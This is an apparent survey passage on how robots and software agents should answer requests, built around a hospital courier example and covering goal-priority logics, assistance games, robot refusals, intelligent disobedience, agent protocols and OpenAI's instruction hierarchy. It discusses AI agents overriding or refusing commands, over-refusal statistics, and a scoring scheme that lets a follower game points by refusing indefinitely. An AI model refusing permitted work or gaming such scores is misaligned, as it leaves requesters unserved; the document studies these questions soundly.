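An agent adopts a new goal at a particular priority level, and the goals at that level and below each move down one. Khan and Lespérance prove that the agent will pursue the new goal if that goal is consistent with those it is pursuing at higher levels, even if it conflicts with lower ones. How the agent chooses the level therefore determines which of the three rules for answering a request it follows. A courier is benevolent if it puts every request at the top, helpful if it puts every request at the bottom, and reassessing if it chooses the level according to what is at stake.

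The list also prevents one of the problems with obeying the latest request. An agent can't adopt a goal it already has, even an inactive one, so once Willie has both Fred's beer and Sally's rescue on its list, Fred can't move the beer to the top by asking for it again.

Strict levels also stop minor goals from adding up to outweigh a major one, as they could when Luck and d'Inverno's agents added up scores. But they also let a slightly more important goal displace any number of less important ones. Khan and Lespérance give the example of an agent that wants, in order of priority, to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy. It believes that the PhD is incompatible with either of the other two, so it sets out to be rich and happy. Then it goes bankrupt. Being rich is now impossible, so the PhD becomes active and happiness becomes inactive, even though the bankruptcy did not make happiness impossible.

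They require a complete ranking, with no two goals at the same level. They argue that if two equally ranked goals conflict, the theory doesn't specify what a rational agent should do. Shapiro and Brewka's earlier system allowed ties, and its agent could switch from one goal to another even though nothing relevant had changed.

### Optimizing and committed agents

An agent that reconsiders its goals after every event is an ideal reasoner, but it would be hard to build and rely on. Khan (2018), in *Rational Agents*, calls such an agent "optimizing" and points out that it spends a lot of effort recalculating its intentions and that programmers find its behaviour hard to predict. The same worry led Bratman and colleagues to value settled plans.

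Khan's alternative is a "committed" agent. Its goals must be consistent from the start, and it deletes any goal that becomes impossible or conflicts with a more important one. It can't adopt a new goal that conflicts with anything it is already pursuing, however important the new goal is. The agent in the earlier example could not have had the PhD as a goal, so it would go bankrupt and remain happy.

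A committed courier is essentially a helpful one. It refuses Y's bleeding patient because it is pursuing the delivery. It could help if it dropped the delivery first, and Khan notes that an agent may drop a goal to make room for a new one. But the theory describes only what happens when an agent drops a goal, not when it should. An optimizing courier would stop for the patient, but it would also have to reconsider every decision. Khan and Lespérance suggested a compromise in 2010, an agent that keeps its goals and reconsiders them only under specific conditions, but left it for future work. The hospital might choose the word "bleeding" as one such condition.

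### Sixteen ways to respond

Both of Khan's agents decide by rank. De Giacomo and Lespérance start instead from an agent's general manner towards other people. Their family-therapy model sorts possible futures by whether they satisfy the agent's own goal, $\psi_1$, and the other's proposal, $\psi_2$. The agent's new goal is:

$$(u_4 \wedge \psi_1 \wedge \psi_2) \vee (u_3 \wedge \psi_1 \wedge \neg\psi_2) \vee (u_2 \wedge \neg\psi_1 \wedge \psi_2) \vee (u_1 \wedge \neg\psi_1 \wedge \neg\psi_2)$$

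Each $u$ is 1 if the agent will accept futures of that kind and 0 if it won't. The sixteen possible combinations of the four values are the sixteen styles. The sharer has only $u_4$ set to 1, the maintainer has $u_3$ and $u_4$, and the acceptor has $u_2$ and $u_4$.

The program for each style consists of dropping a goal and then adopting one, using a version of the prioritised list. The acceptor drops its old goal and puts the other's in its place. The sharer keeps its old goal and puts the combined goal just above it. If X is carrying its sample when Y asks about the door, the results are:

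| Style | X has five minutes to spare | X has no time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Sharer | Holds the door and delivers on time | Delivers on time |
| Maintainer | Delivers on time, and may or may not hold the door | Delivers on time |
| Acceptor | Holds the door, and may or may not deliver on time | Holds the door |

With no time to spare, the sharer's combined goal is impossible and therefore inactive, so X pursues the next goal in its ranking, the delivery. The sharer behaves like a helpful agent in both columns. The maintainer is less helpful because it doesn't adopt Y's goal even when it easily could. The acceptor gives up its delivery goal even when it could achieve both, which the request didn't require.

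Many of the other styles would be strange in a courier. The "Mary-Mary quite contrary" style rejects whatever the other person proposes, including things the agent already wanted. If a dispatcher reminded such a courier to be on time, it would aim to be late. De Giacomo and Lespérance were thinking of companions and characters in games, which this could make more lifelike. In experiments they cite, people used all sixteen styles, but mostly the maintainer and sharer styles, though this isn't evidence of how people should respond.

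The style is also an input to the program. X can't use the program to work out whether Y's patient justifies stopping, because someone must first decide whether X will be a maintainer or an acceptor on this occasion. De Giacomo and Lespérance leave the choice of style for future work.

### A limit on each value

Lalieu, Zurek and van Engers (2025), in *Model of the Influence of External Signals on the Trust*, instead set a limit on what the hearer will sacrifice. They score how well a plan satisfies each of the agent's values, such as punctuality or safety. A new plan is acceptable only if the loss on every value is below that value's threshold:

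$$\Phi_v(\text{old plan}) - \Phi_v(\text{new plan}) < \Gamma_v \quad \text{for every value } v$$

They call the threshold the agent's "benevolence", so an agent can be more benevolent in this sense about one value than another. Benevolence is the requester's estimate of the hearer, and the requester can use it to decide whom to ask.

Y's estimate of X's threshold changes with experience. Suppose Y knows nothing about X and assumes that X's threshold for punctuality lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate is the midpoint, 0.5. X then agrees to a short detour that reduces punctuality by 0.2, which raises the lower bound to 0.2 and the estimate to 0.6. Later X refuses to hold a door because that would reduce punctuality by 0.7, so the upper bound falls to 0.7 and the estimate to 0.45. Y now expects X to accept a reduction of 0.4 and refuse one of 0.5. To make this calculation, Y must know which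 value made X refuse, and Lalieu and colleagues concede that requesters often won't know this.

If X used the same test to make its own decisions, it would have trouble with emergencies. The test measures only losses, and holding the door for five minutes makes X equally late whether Y has an armchair or a bleeding patient. X must therefore give both requests the same answer. With a low threshold, X refuses both and leaves the patient waiting, while with a high one it accepts both and makes the sample late for the sake of an armchair. The test is better suited to setting outer limits, such as never accepting more than a slight loss of safety, than to choosing between requests within them.

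### What the designer has to supply

Each method depends on judgements that someone has to make before X meets Y:

| Method | What X needs in advance | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Increased Coherence Model | Labels for sources, a list of core beliefs, and rules connecting beliefs | Which goal matters more |
| Collaborative negotiation | Strengths of beliefs, a threshold for asking, and a model of what Y believes | Conflicts that remain once both agree on the facts |
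| Prioritised goals | A level for every goal, including each new request | How sure X should be of the facts |
| Response styles | A style for the occasion | Why that style is the right one |
| Value thresholds | A score for each plan on each value, and a limit for each value | Whether a benefit justifies a loss |

Labels for sources are probably the easiest to provide, since a machine can record where its information came from and use the same ranking of sources for every subject. A complete ranking of goals is harder to provide. The hospital could rank broad classes, such as emergencies, timed deliveries and favours, but it would still have to break ties within a class. X would also have to decide which class a request belonged to, which requires knowing whether Y really has a bleeding patient.

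A designer could therefore use the Increased Coherence Model to establish the facts and a prioritised list to choose the goal. The two don't fit together perfectly, because Khan and Lespérance's agents reason from knowledge, which is always true, while X has only beliefs of varying strength. Suppose Y says, "I think somebody's bleeding back there." This weak testimony ties with the default that corridors are usually free of emergencies, so if connectivity doesn't break the tie, conservation makes X disbelieve it and drive on. If Y had spoken more firmly, X would have believed it completely, and the emergency would have gone to the top of the list. Neither method lets X give a little weight to a small chance of something serious. X would do better to copy the car owner, who asked somebody else when the assistant sounded unsure. Asking Y "Are you certain?" would take a few seconds and might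 help X more than any refinement of the ranking.

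## Whether refusing can serve the requester better than complying

All three rules treat adopting the requested goal as the way to help the requester. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, a review by Briggs, Williams and colleagues of research on robots that turn down commands, gives an example where this fails. A contractor laying a floor asks a robot for one more plank, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The robot has done what the contractor asked but left the contractor worse off. If requests can be such a poor guide to what people want, a hearer might sometimes help more by refusing.

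### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) express this idea mathematically, using a kind of assistance game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles behind such games: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

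In the 2017 model, the person gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is the same for both of them:

$$R(s,a) = \theta^{T}\phi(s,a)$$

Here $\phi$ lists the action's features, such as how late it makes a sample, and $\theta$ is the weight the person gives to each feature. Only the person knows $\theta$. The person also makes mistakes, and in the simple version of the model, where each step is independent of the next, gives order $a$ with probability

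$$P(a) \propto e^{R(s,a)/\beta}$$

The person is more likely to give a better order than a worse one, and $\beta$ sets how erratic they are. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the person almost always gives the best order. If it is very large, the orders are practically random.

A robot can estimate a person's preferences, $\theta$, from all their orders so far and take whichever action is best according to that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that if this robot averages over all the preferences the person might have, weighted by their probability given the orders, it can expect to do at least as well at every step as a robot that obeys every order. Obeying is always one of its options, so it disobeys only when it expects something else to be better. Milli and colleagues also prove that it obeys every order if and only if the person never makes a mistake.

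In the courier example, suppose Y works on the ward that is waiting for the sample, so Y might also prefer an on-time delivery. X thinks there is an 80% chance that Y would be better off by 2 points if X delivered, and a 20% chance that Y would be better off by 2 points if X held the door. With $\beta = 2$, the value in the paper's simulations, Y gives the right order about 73% of the time. When Y says to hold the door, the probability that Y is better off that way rises from 20% to only 40%, so X drives on. If Y repeats the order, the probability rises to 65%, and X stops.

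Repeating a request has no effect on Cohen and Levesque's helpful agent, but here it counts as evidence. The calculation assumes that Y reconsiders the request each time. If Y only repeats it more insistently, X gains little new information.

A simpler robot ignores its prior beliefs and uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the preferences that make the orders most probable. Such an X would hold the door at the first request, because Y is more likely to ask if Y prefers it held. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot follows a person's first order whenever any other robot that acts on an estimate of $\theta$ would. They see this as an advantage because it gives people the benefit of the doubt. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and earned more as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. It learned more slowly from the most erratic people but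 eventually gained the most with them.

These results justify refusing only when it benefits the requester. X's delivery matters in the model only as much as Y cares about it. If Y has no interest in the sample and wants only to move an armchair, a refusal serves the laboratory rather than Y, so X needs some other justification.

### When the hearer has the wrong model

The proofs assume that the robot's model of the person is correct, but Milli and colleagues also considered incorrect models. The maximum likelihood robot takes the same actions whether or not it is right about how erratic the person is, but the theoretically optimal robot may act differently if it is wrong.

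A more serious problem arises if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose X's model includes lateness and battery use but nothing about patients. Y has a bleeding patient and keeps telling X to hold doors. No combination of weights on lateness and battery use explains these orders, so X treats them as mistakes. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Irrelevant extra features were much less harmful, because they made the robot more obedient and it still eventually learned the right preferences.

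Milli and colleagues propose a trial period to detect when a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, but checks for each one whether it would have obeyed if that were the only order it had ever received. A maximum likelihood robot with a good model should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. In simulation, this check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. It can fail if a wrong model happens to explain the orders. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

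Later work supports their caution. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with several kinds of irrationality, and compared a robot that had the correct model of each person's irrationality with one that always assumed random errors like those in the 2017 model. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality. One simulated person was short-sighted and went to a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away. The robot that assumed random errors concluded that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the distant one.

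A robot can also be wrong about what else the person could have done. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper who had no real chance to assess the cheaper of two packages buys the other, and the robot wrongly concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, this kind of error leads a robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. X could make a similar mistake if there were a porter round the corner whom Y couldn't see. X might conclude that Y had some reason to want a robot at the door, and so not mention the porter.

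Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that even small biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred preferences if someone constructs the biases for that purpose. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred preferences grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, but a robot whose model is only roughly right has no general guarantee of doing better than an obedient one.

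### The robot at the edge of the table

A hearer can also find out that a request is a mistake by objecting to it. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built a robot that does this. They list five conditions for accepting a directive, which X could put to itself as questions:

1. **Knowledge.** Do I know how to hold a door?
2. **Capacity.** Am I physically able to?
3. **Goal priority and timing.** Can I do it right now?
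4. **Social role and obligation.** Does my role oblige me to do it for Y?
5. **Normative permissibility.** Would it violate any principle?

X meets the first two conditions but fails the third. It helps Y to know which condition failed. If X can't hold doors at all, Y should look for a different kind of helper, but if X is just busy, Y could ask the next courier.

For the last two conditions, Briggs and Scheutz give a rule for goal adoption:

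$$\text{obl}(\alpha,\varphi) \wedge \neg\text{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi) \Rightarrow \text{goal}(\alpha,\varphi)$$

Agent $\alpha$ adopts the goal $\varphi$ if it has an obligation to achieve $\varphi$ and no permission to leave it undone. The obligation depends on the requester's role. In the demonstration, permission is granted only for safety reasons, so an agent may decline anything that could harm someone, including itself. The paper has no comparable rule for the third condition, which matters most to the courier.

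In the demonstration, a small humanoid robot called a Nao stands on a table. It sits down and stands up when a person tells it to. Then the person tells it to walk forward. The software accepts the goal and starts its walking routine, which first checks the sonar and finds no surface ahead. The routine fails, and the robot replies that it can't do that "as there is no support ahead". The person repeats the command. The robot now has a stored belief about the edge, so the safety rule blocks the goal before the routine starts, and the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person says, "I will catch you." The robot says okay but doesn't walk until the person gives the command a third time.

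The promise works because the robot's rule about edges allows exceptions. With an absolute ban on edges, the robot would never have moved, and a blindly obedient robot would have walked off at the first command, whether or not the person had noticed the edge. This robot refuses until the person has dealt with its objection, then does what they asked.

Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue that saying no is how people usually begin to sort out misunderstandings. They rewrite an Isaac Asimov story in which engineers on Mercury send a robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium. Fumes near the deposit could damage Speedy, and because nobody has told it that the engineers will die without the selenium, it gets stuck circling the deposit. In the new version, Speedy radios that it can't collect the selenium because of the fumes. An engineer explains that their lives depend on it, and Speedy goes. The refusal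 helps because it prompts the engineer to supply a fact that should have been in the order.

Briggs and Scheutz describe their conversations as proofs of concept. They hand-wrote the procedure for generating explanations and had not yet tested the system with ordinary users.

### Guide dogs and intelligent disobedience

A familiar example of a helpful refusal is a guide dog that won't step into the road when a car is coming. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. *R-HTN* (2026), which describes a planning program that can rebel against its user, cites Ira Chaleff's phrase "pause and assess" for this behaviour. The dog crosses once it is safe, so the handler still reaches the other side, a few seconds later.

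Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, wants artificial teammates to be able to disobey commands. The process has five steps. The agent keeps a standing aim, such as the handler's safety, works out what the handler currently wants, infers how the handler plans to get it, and checks whether the plan fits both the standing aim and the handler's current goal. If it doesn't, the agent mediates by suggesting another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the command.

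The third step lets the agent object to an order that is harmless in itself. For example, a handler may ask a guide robot to take the next turn. The turn is safe, but the route later reaches a crossing the handler can't manage, so the robot can suggest another route before they turn. Similarly, X could warn Y that the corridor beyond the door is closed, which would help Y more than holding the door for five minutes.

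Mirsky's example of a grammar checker is less convincing. The checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. Unlike the handler, who can't see the car, this user has seen the suggestion and rejected it, perhaps because the document quotes someone else's mistake. Overriding an order is much easier to defend when the agent knows something the requester doesn't. Mirsky also recommends studying disobedience first in teams whose members share all their objectives, which excludes a courier whose delivery may not matter to the person at the door.

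*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the handler and dog as a leader who proposes actions and a follower who obeys or disobeys. The leader can recognise an action that leads straight to the goal, but only the follower can tell which of the others are harmful. The follower gains 1 point for refusing a harmful order, loses 1 for refusing a harmless one or obeying a harmful one, and gets nothing for reaching the goal. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that a pair playing optimally will reach the goal if there is a safe route to it.

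The paper also identifies "safety traps", places from which no harmless action ever leads to the goal. The follower can stay in a trap forever, earning a point for each harmful order it refuses, while the leader remains unharmed but never reaches the goal.

The scoring can create the same problem even where there is a way out. Suppose a handler at a junction chooses at random among four orders, three of them harmful and one that leads towards the goal. On average, a follower that refuses everything gains 3 points and loses 1 for every four orders, and it can do this indefinitely. If it obeys the good order, they leave the junction and it stops gaining points. Hornig and Mirsky answer the general worry by saying that a leader can keep giving orders that lead to the goal, so that the follower loses points by refusing them. But the handler at this junction can't tell which order that is. A designer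 who wants refusals to benefit the requester would also have to make the follower's score depend partly on whether the requester reaches the goal.

### How people react to a refusal

A refusal can be correct and still make people less willing to work with a robot. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people, mostly young and based in Ukraine, to read about ten risky requests to a robot. In one, a supervisor asks the robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot either complied, refused and expressed concern about someone getting hurt, or refused and offered a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the robot was 2.84 when it complied, 6.11 when it refused with concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative.

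Those differences are large, but every request in the study was clearly dangerous. The results show that people don't trust a robot that obeys a bad order, so we still don't know how they feel about one that refuses a good order. The study also included no blunt refusal for comparison.

*Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) varied the wording of a robot's refusal. In the study, 58 people watched videos of a robot teaching two students a board game. When one student leaves the room, the other asks the robot either to give a hint or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. The robot replies with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me…") or with a rebuke that calls the request wrong.

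Participants rated harshness from 0 to 100, with 50 as just right. They found the question about right for the hint and the rebuke far too harsh. There was weak evidence that the rebuke suited the wallet better and that the question was too soft for it. The robot became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked someone for wanting a hint. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot in doubt should choose the milder wording. Y has done nothing wrong by asking for help with a door, so X has no reason to rebuke Y.

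Refusals also change what people do. In experiments that Briggs, Williams and colleagues review, participants told a robot to knock over towers of drinks cans, including a red one it had just built. The robot protested about the red tower and grew visibly distressed if they insisted. Nearly everyone who still had other towers left moved on to one of those. Those who returned to the red tower usually repeated the command, but roughly a third to a half of all participants ended the task before the robot ran out of refusals. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which did no moral reasoning of its own. People gave up a harmless part of their task because a machine objected, so a mistaken refusal could leave a requester worse off even when they have the power to insist.

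### Why a refusal still needs an answer

*Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* (Traum and Allen, 1994) explains why X, if it decides not to help, should at least reply rather than roll past. Its example is a stranger who asks for the time. The two people share no plan, and the hearer may not care whether the stranger finds out, yet people usually respond. This is hard to explain with theories in which a hearer responds because they have adopted the speaker's goal.

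Traum and Allen's explanation is that social rules create obligations separate from the hearer's goals. Under the rules they list, a request obliges the hearer to accept or reject it and to tell the requester which. Only acceptance creates an obligation to do what was asked. For example, a politician at a press conference who is determined not to answer a question still has to say something.

They built this into a dialogue program that helps plan rail shipments. In each cycle, the program deals with its obligations first, then with actions it already intends, and considers new goals last. A courier designed this way would tell Y that it can't stop, then continue on its way. Replying takes a second or two and leaves its commitment to the delivery intact.

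*Social Goals in Conversational Cooperation* (Boella, Damiano and Lesmo, 2000) offers a different explanation, in which the hearer replies because it prefers not to offend people. The hearer predicts how the requester will react to each possible response and considers any offence when choosing one. Replying takes so little effort that people interpret silence as hostility. A bare "no" may also offend, because the requester may think the hearer could have helped but didn't want to.

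In a worked example from Boella and colleagues, someone in the middle of a task is asked the time but has a broken watch. Explaining this takes 3 units of time and 3 of effort, which amounts to a loss of 45 points under the weights they chose. Ignoring the person would cause offence, a loss of at least 160 points. The hearer therefore explains and then goes back to the task. Different weights could change the result, and Boella and colleagues mention that someone about to miss a train might not reply at all.

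The two accounts differ when the requester can't take offence. If Y were another robot, a courier concerned only with avoiding offence would have no reason to answer, while one that followed Traum and Allen's rules would answer anyway. The rules give the better result, because even a robot waiting at a door needs to know whether to ask someone else. X should also give its reason. Holding a door is normally such a small favour that an unexplained refusal would seem rude, and "I have an urgent sample" gives Y something to respond to.

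### Asking what the request is for

Instead of either holding the door or refusing, X can ask Y why the door needs to be open and look for another way to achieve Y's purpose. Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum (2003), in *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation*, give a formal account of this approach, which they take from books about negotiation between people. In a standard example, two children fight over a banana. One wants to eat it, and the other wants the peel so that the teacher will slip on it. Once they explain this, both can have what they want.

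Rahwan and colleagues represent a goal together with the beliefs that justify it, the subgoals needed to achieve it and the higher goals it serves. They write $\text{instr}(g, g')$ when goal $g$ contributes to a higher goal $g'$, and $\text{achieve}(P, g')$ when a set of goals $P$ is enough to achieve $g'$. The hearer looks for a $P$ that achieves the higher goal and doesn't include $g$. For the courier:

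- $g$ is that X holds the door.
- $g'$ is that Y's trolley gets through.
- $P$ is that Y wedges the door with a chair and pushes the trolley through.

If Y accepts the plan, Y no longer needs X to hold the door, and the goal conflict ends without either of them giving up anything they cared about.

Their main example is a conversation about a used car. The buyer wants an estate car for $10,000, and the seller refuses that price. She asks why he wants an estate car, and he says he needs a big car. She points out that modern saloons are big too, and they agree on a saloon for $10,000. The seller could also have challenged his higher goal by asking why he needs a big car, but he has a big family, so the need would have been hard to dispute.

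The paper reports no experiments, but Kuzmenko and Shvai provide some evidence from a simulation in which programs learn how to answer risky commands. When they removed the options to ask for clarification or propose an alternative, the share of risky commands that led to harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and a score for how accurately the program refused fell from 0.81 to 0.46 out of 1. The simulation partly builds in the advantage of having these options, since each clarification automatically halves the uncertainty about risk and the program earns a bonus for proposing alternatives. The results still show how much a program can lose if it can only obey or refuse.

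A hearer that suggests alternatives may not be impartial. Rahwan and colleagues mention a travel agent who recommends a different airline because it pays her a higher commission. X wants to get away, so it has a reason to be too optimistic about the chair. Y should decide whether the chair will do, because Y knows more about the trolley.

Sometimes there is no alternative, for example when the door is a fire door that nobody is allowed to wedge and no one else is nearby. X has then spent a few seconds learning that the conflict is real. It also knows why Y needs the door, which a reassessing courier has to know before it can compare the request with the delivery.

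### The reply from the defender of compliance

Even if people sometimes ask for the wrong thing, a defender of compliance can doubt that the hearer will know when. Suppose the hearer spots 90% of the requests that the requester would regret, but also misjudges 10% of the sensible ones. If one request in ten is a mistake, then out of 1,000 requests the hearer rightly refuses 90 and wrongly refuses another 90. If only one in a hundred is a mistake, it rightly refuses 9 and wrongly refuses 99. A hearer with good judgement can therefore be wrong most of the times it refuses, because so few requests are mistakes.

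Refusing had a similar drawback in Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation. A program that obeyed every command caused harm on 70% of risky ones. A simple rule that refused whenever the estimated risk was too high reduced this to 26%, and 91% of its refusals were justified. A program that learned by trial and error reduced it to 0.5%, but it refused nearly twice as often and only 78% of its refusals were justified. It made about four unjustified refusals per session, compared with one for the simple rule. When they tested learned programs on unfamiliar kinds of people and with noisier information, the basic one refused about twice as often as before and still caused more harm.

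The requester usually suffers from these errors. If X wrongly decides that Y doesn't need the door held, X arrives on time and Y has to manage the door and the trolley alone. X may never find out that it was wrong, and so may never get the chance to correct its model.

This is a strong argument against refusing whenever the hearer thinks it knows better, but it doesn't justify obeying every order. A guide dog that wrongly refuses to cross a road delays its handler briefly, while a correct refusal may save the handler's life, so even a dog that is usually wrong can be worth having. The robot on the table could likewise risk objecting, because the person only had to answer the objection and repeat the command. A refusal is much harder to justify if the requester can't easily reverse it, or if the hearer does something else instead.

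The courier's refusal is of this harder kind, because by the time Y has found a better argument, X may be at the other end of the building. X also has no special knowledge of what Y needs, so unless it has noticed something Y hasn't, such as a closed corridor, it should assume Y has a good reason to want the door held. X may still refuse because the laboratory needs the sample, but it should give that reason and not claim to be acting for Y's good.

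## Whether the answer should depend on who is asking

The 2005 system does not distinguish between requesters, although Shapiro and colleagues thought an owner's request should displace a stranger's. They also suggested giving some types of request more weight, and left both ideas for later work.

A fuller version of their suggestion is a mixed rule in which the hearer almost automatically adopts requests from anyone with authority over it, and reassesses requests from everyone else. X would go wherever the dispatcher sent it, but would ask a visitor why the door needed holding.

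Adding this to the 2005 system requires more than exempting the dispatcher from the conflict test. Suppose X has agreed to hold a door for a visitor, and the dispatcher then asks for a delivery that leaves no time to hold the door. X must first restore the futures that the visitor's request removed, or there would be no futures left for it to want. In the 2005 system, only the visitor can trigger this, by cancelling the request. The mixed rule in effect lets the dispatcher cancel other people's requests, so someone should tell the visitor when that happens.

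### The case for ranking requesters

The mixed rule keeps much of the appeal of unconditional compliance. The dispatcher can plan a series of jobs assuming every courier will do its part, and a stranger can't end a delivery just by asking for something else. X also saves the time it would have spent weighing the dispatcher's instructions.

Ranking people is also easier than ranking goals. The hospital knows who its dispatcher is before any request arrives, but it can't list everything anyone might ask a courier to do. And if X obeys a bad instruction from the dispatcher, the hospital knows whose decision it was.

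It is hard to decide what a courier should do when a stranger's request conflicts with an earlier one from the dispatcher. Nearly all of the courier's goals come from the dispatcher. If none of those goals can ever give way, the courier can reconsider almost nothing, and a bleeding patient will have to wait like anyone else. If the courier may drop the dispatcher's task whenever it prefers a stranger's, any sufficiently persuasive stranger can override the dispatcher.

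A middle option is for X to treat Y's request as information about what the dispatcher would want. The dispatcher asked for the sample by 10:00 without knowing about the patient, and might well give a different instruction now, so X can call and ask. The dispatcher still makes the decision, but what Y says can change it.

### What the standards for agents require

Published standards for software agents mostly leave the choice of rule to the hearer's designer. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA 2002), an association of companies and universities, wrote a protocol for one program to ask another to do something. The hearer decides whether to accept, and sends a "refuse" message if it doesn't. If it accepts, it may need to send an "agree" message, but it can skip this if, for example, it can finish the job before the requester's deadline for a reply. Once it has agreed, it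 must report whether it finished or failed.

The FIPA protocol therefore requires the hearer to answer a request, but not to adopt the requested goal. Benevolent, helpful and reassessing couriers could all follow it, because it sets no condition on how the hearer decides or who is asking. If X agreed to hold a door for a visitor and then left because the dispatcher called, the protocol would require X to send the visitor a failure message. A requester can cancel at any point, but the hearer may reply that the cancellation has failed, and the protocol gives an owner no special power to make the hearer stop.

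Smith, Cohen and colleagues, in *Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory*, wanted a request to commit the requester as well. On their definition, Y must tell X if Y no longer wants the door held. They point out that FIPA's definition has no such requirement, so Y could find a chair to wedge the door and leave X standing there. They define a refusal as follows:

$$(\text{REFUSE } x\; y\; a\; p) = (\text{INF } x\; y\; \Box\neg(\text{PWAG } x\; y\; (\text{DONE } x\; a)\; (\text{PWAG } y\; x\; (\text{DONE } x\; a)\; p)))$$

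INF means that x informs y of what follows, and p is the reason behind the request. A PWAG is a persistent goal that an agent must make sure the other agent knows about if it finds the goal achieved, impossible or pointless. So x tells y that x will never be committed to doing a on the grounds that y wants it.

"Never" is too strong for a courier that reassesses, because it might agree a minute later if it hears about a patient. X would do better to say only that it can't stop as things stand. But the rest of the definition suits the mixed rule well. Smith and colleagues note that an agent that has refused may still do the act. X can turn Y down and then hold the same door on the dispatcher's orders, because its new commitment is to the dispatcher.

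Agent2Agent is a newer open standard for AI agents from different makers. According to Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, it is meant to let agents work together without access to one another's internal state. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation describes the protocol's four basic objects: a card that identifies an agent and what it can do, a task, a message, and an artifact, which is the task's output.

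An agent declines a task by marking it "rejected". Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists this as a terminal state, along with completed, failed and canceled, so a requester would presumably have to submit a new task to try again. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* also lists a state that pauses the task until the agent gets more input. A courier could use that state to ask what the door is for before deciding.

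The Agent2Agent documentation hosted by Glama advises servers to authenticate every request and to use standard web error codes when they reject or challenge one. A server uses these codes to turn away a requester, and uses "rejected" to decline a task. Once a requester has proved its identity, the agent still needs a rule for deciding whether to help.

### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI's rules for its own models come closer to the mixed rule. OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The order, from highest to lowest, is:

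| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec |
| System | Other rules and messages from OpenAI |
| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model |
| User | Whoever uses the application |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context can override |
| No authority | The model's own messages, output from tools, and quoted text |

The levels from system to guideline also include default rules from the Spec itself. The model gathers every instruction that might apply, then drops any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-level instruction, are overridden by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

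The model should ignore instructions in tool output or quoted text unless a higher instruction gives them authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a small relaxation of this rule in October 2025. A model may sometimes treat tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, if a user asks a model to repair a program and a project file contains an instruction to run tests after every change, the user would probably want the model to run them.

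The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an earlier version and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints.

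The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives more attention to judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz reports that a model should check with people when it expects they wouldn't endorse their request on reflection. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they have already made.

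In the courier case, this supports calling the dispatcher about the patient. If the dispatcher doesn't answer, what X should do is less clear. Newsroom America's summary lists care for the people affected among the Spec's five values, which favours stopping for the patient. But X would still be acting on a guess about what the dispatcher wants.

OpenAI's treatment of outsiders is also stricter than the mixed rule's. A reassessing courier might help a stranger because it prefers to, whereas a model that follows the Spec gives a stranger's instruction no weight of its own and acts on it only if doing so fits the Spec and what its developer and user want. OpenAI's argument for writing down default rules also applies here. It says that having a model work out the right behaviour from general principles each time, though possible in theory, would be impractical and would make the model less predictable.

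Mowshowitz contrasts the rules of action in the Model Spec with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and thinks the difference has, if anything, grown. An agent that relies more on character can respond better to an emergency nobody foresaw, but people will find it harder to predict whose request it will put first.

### Two requests for one lift

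Suppose the hospital also uses several software agents. An orchestrating agent divides the day's work among sub-agents. One sub-agent books the lift, and another of equal rank manages the beds. At 9:40 the orchestrator asks the lift agent to reserve the only working lift from 9:50 to 9:55 so that X can deliver its sample. At 9:42 the bed agent asks for the lift for the same five minutes, to move a patient to another ward.

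| Rules | What the lift agent does |
|---|---|
| 2005 system | Keeps the orchestrator's booking, because it came first |
| 2005 system with priority for owners | Keeps the orchestrator's booking, whichever came first |
| FIPA | Chooses either request, and sends the other requester a refusal, or a failure message if it had already agreed |
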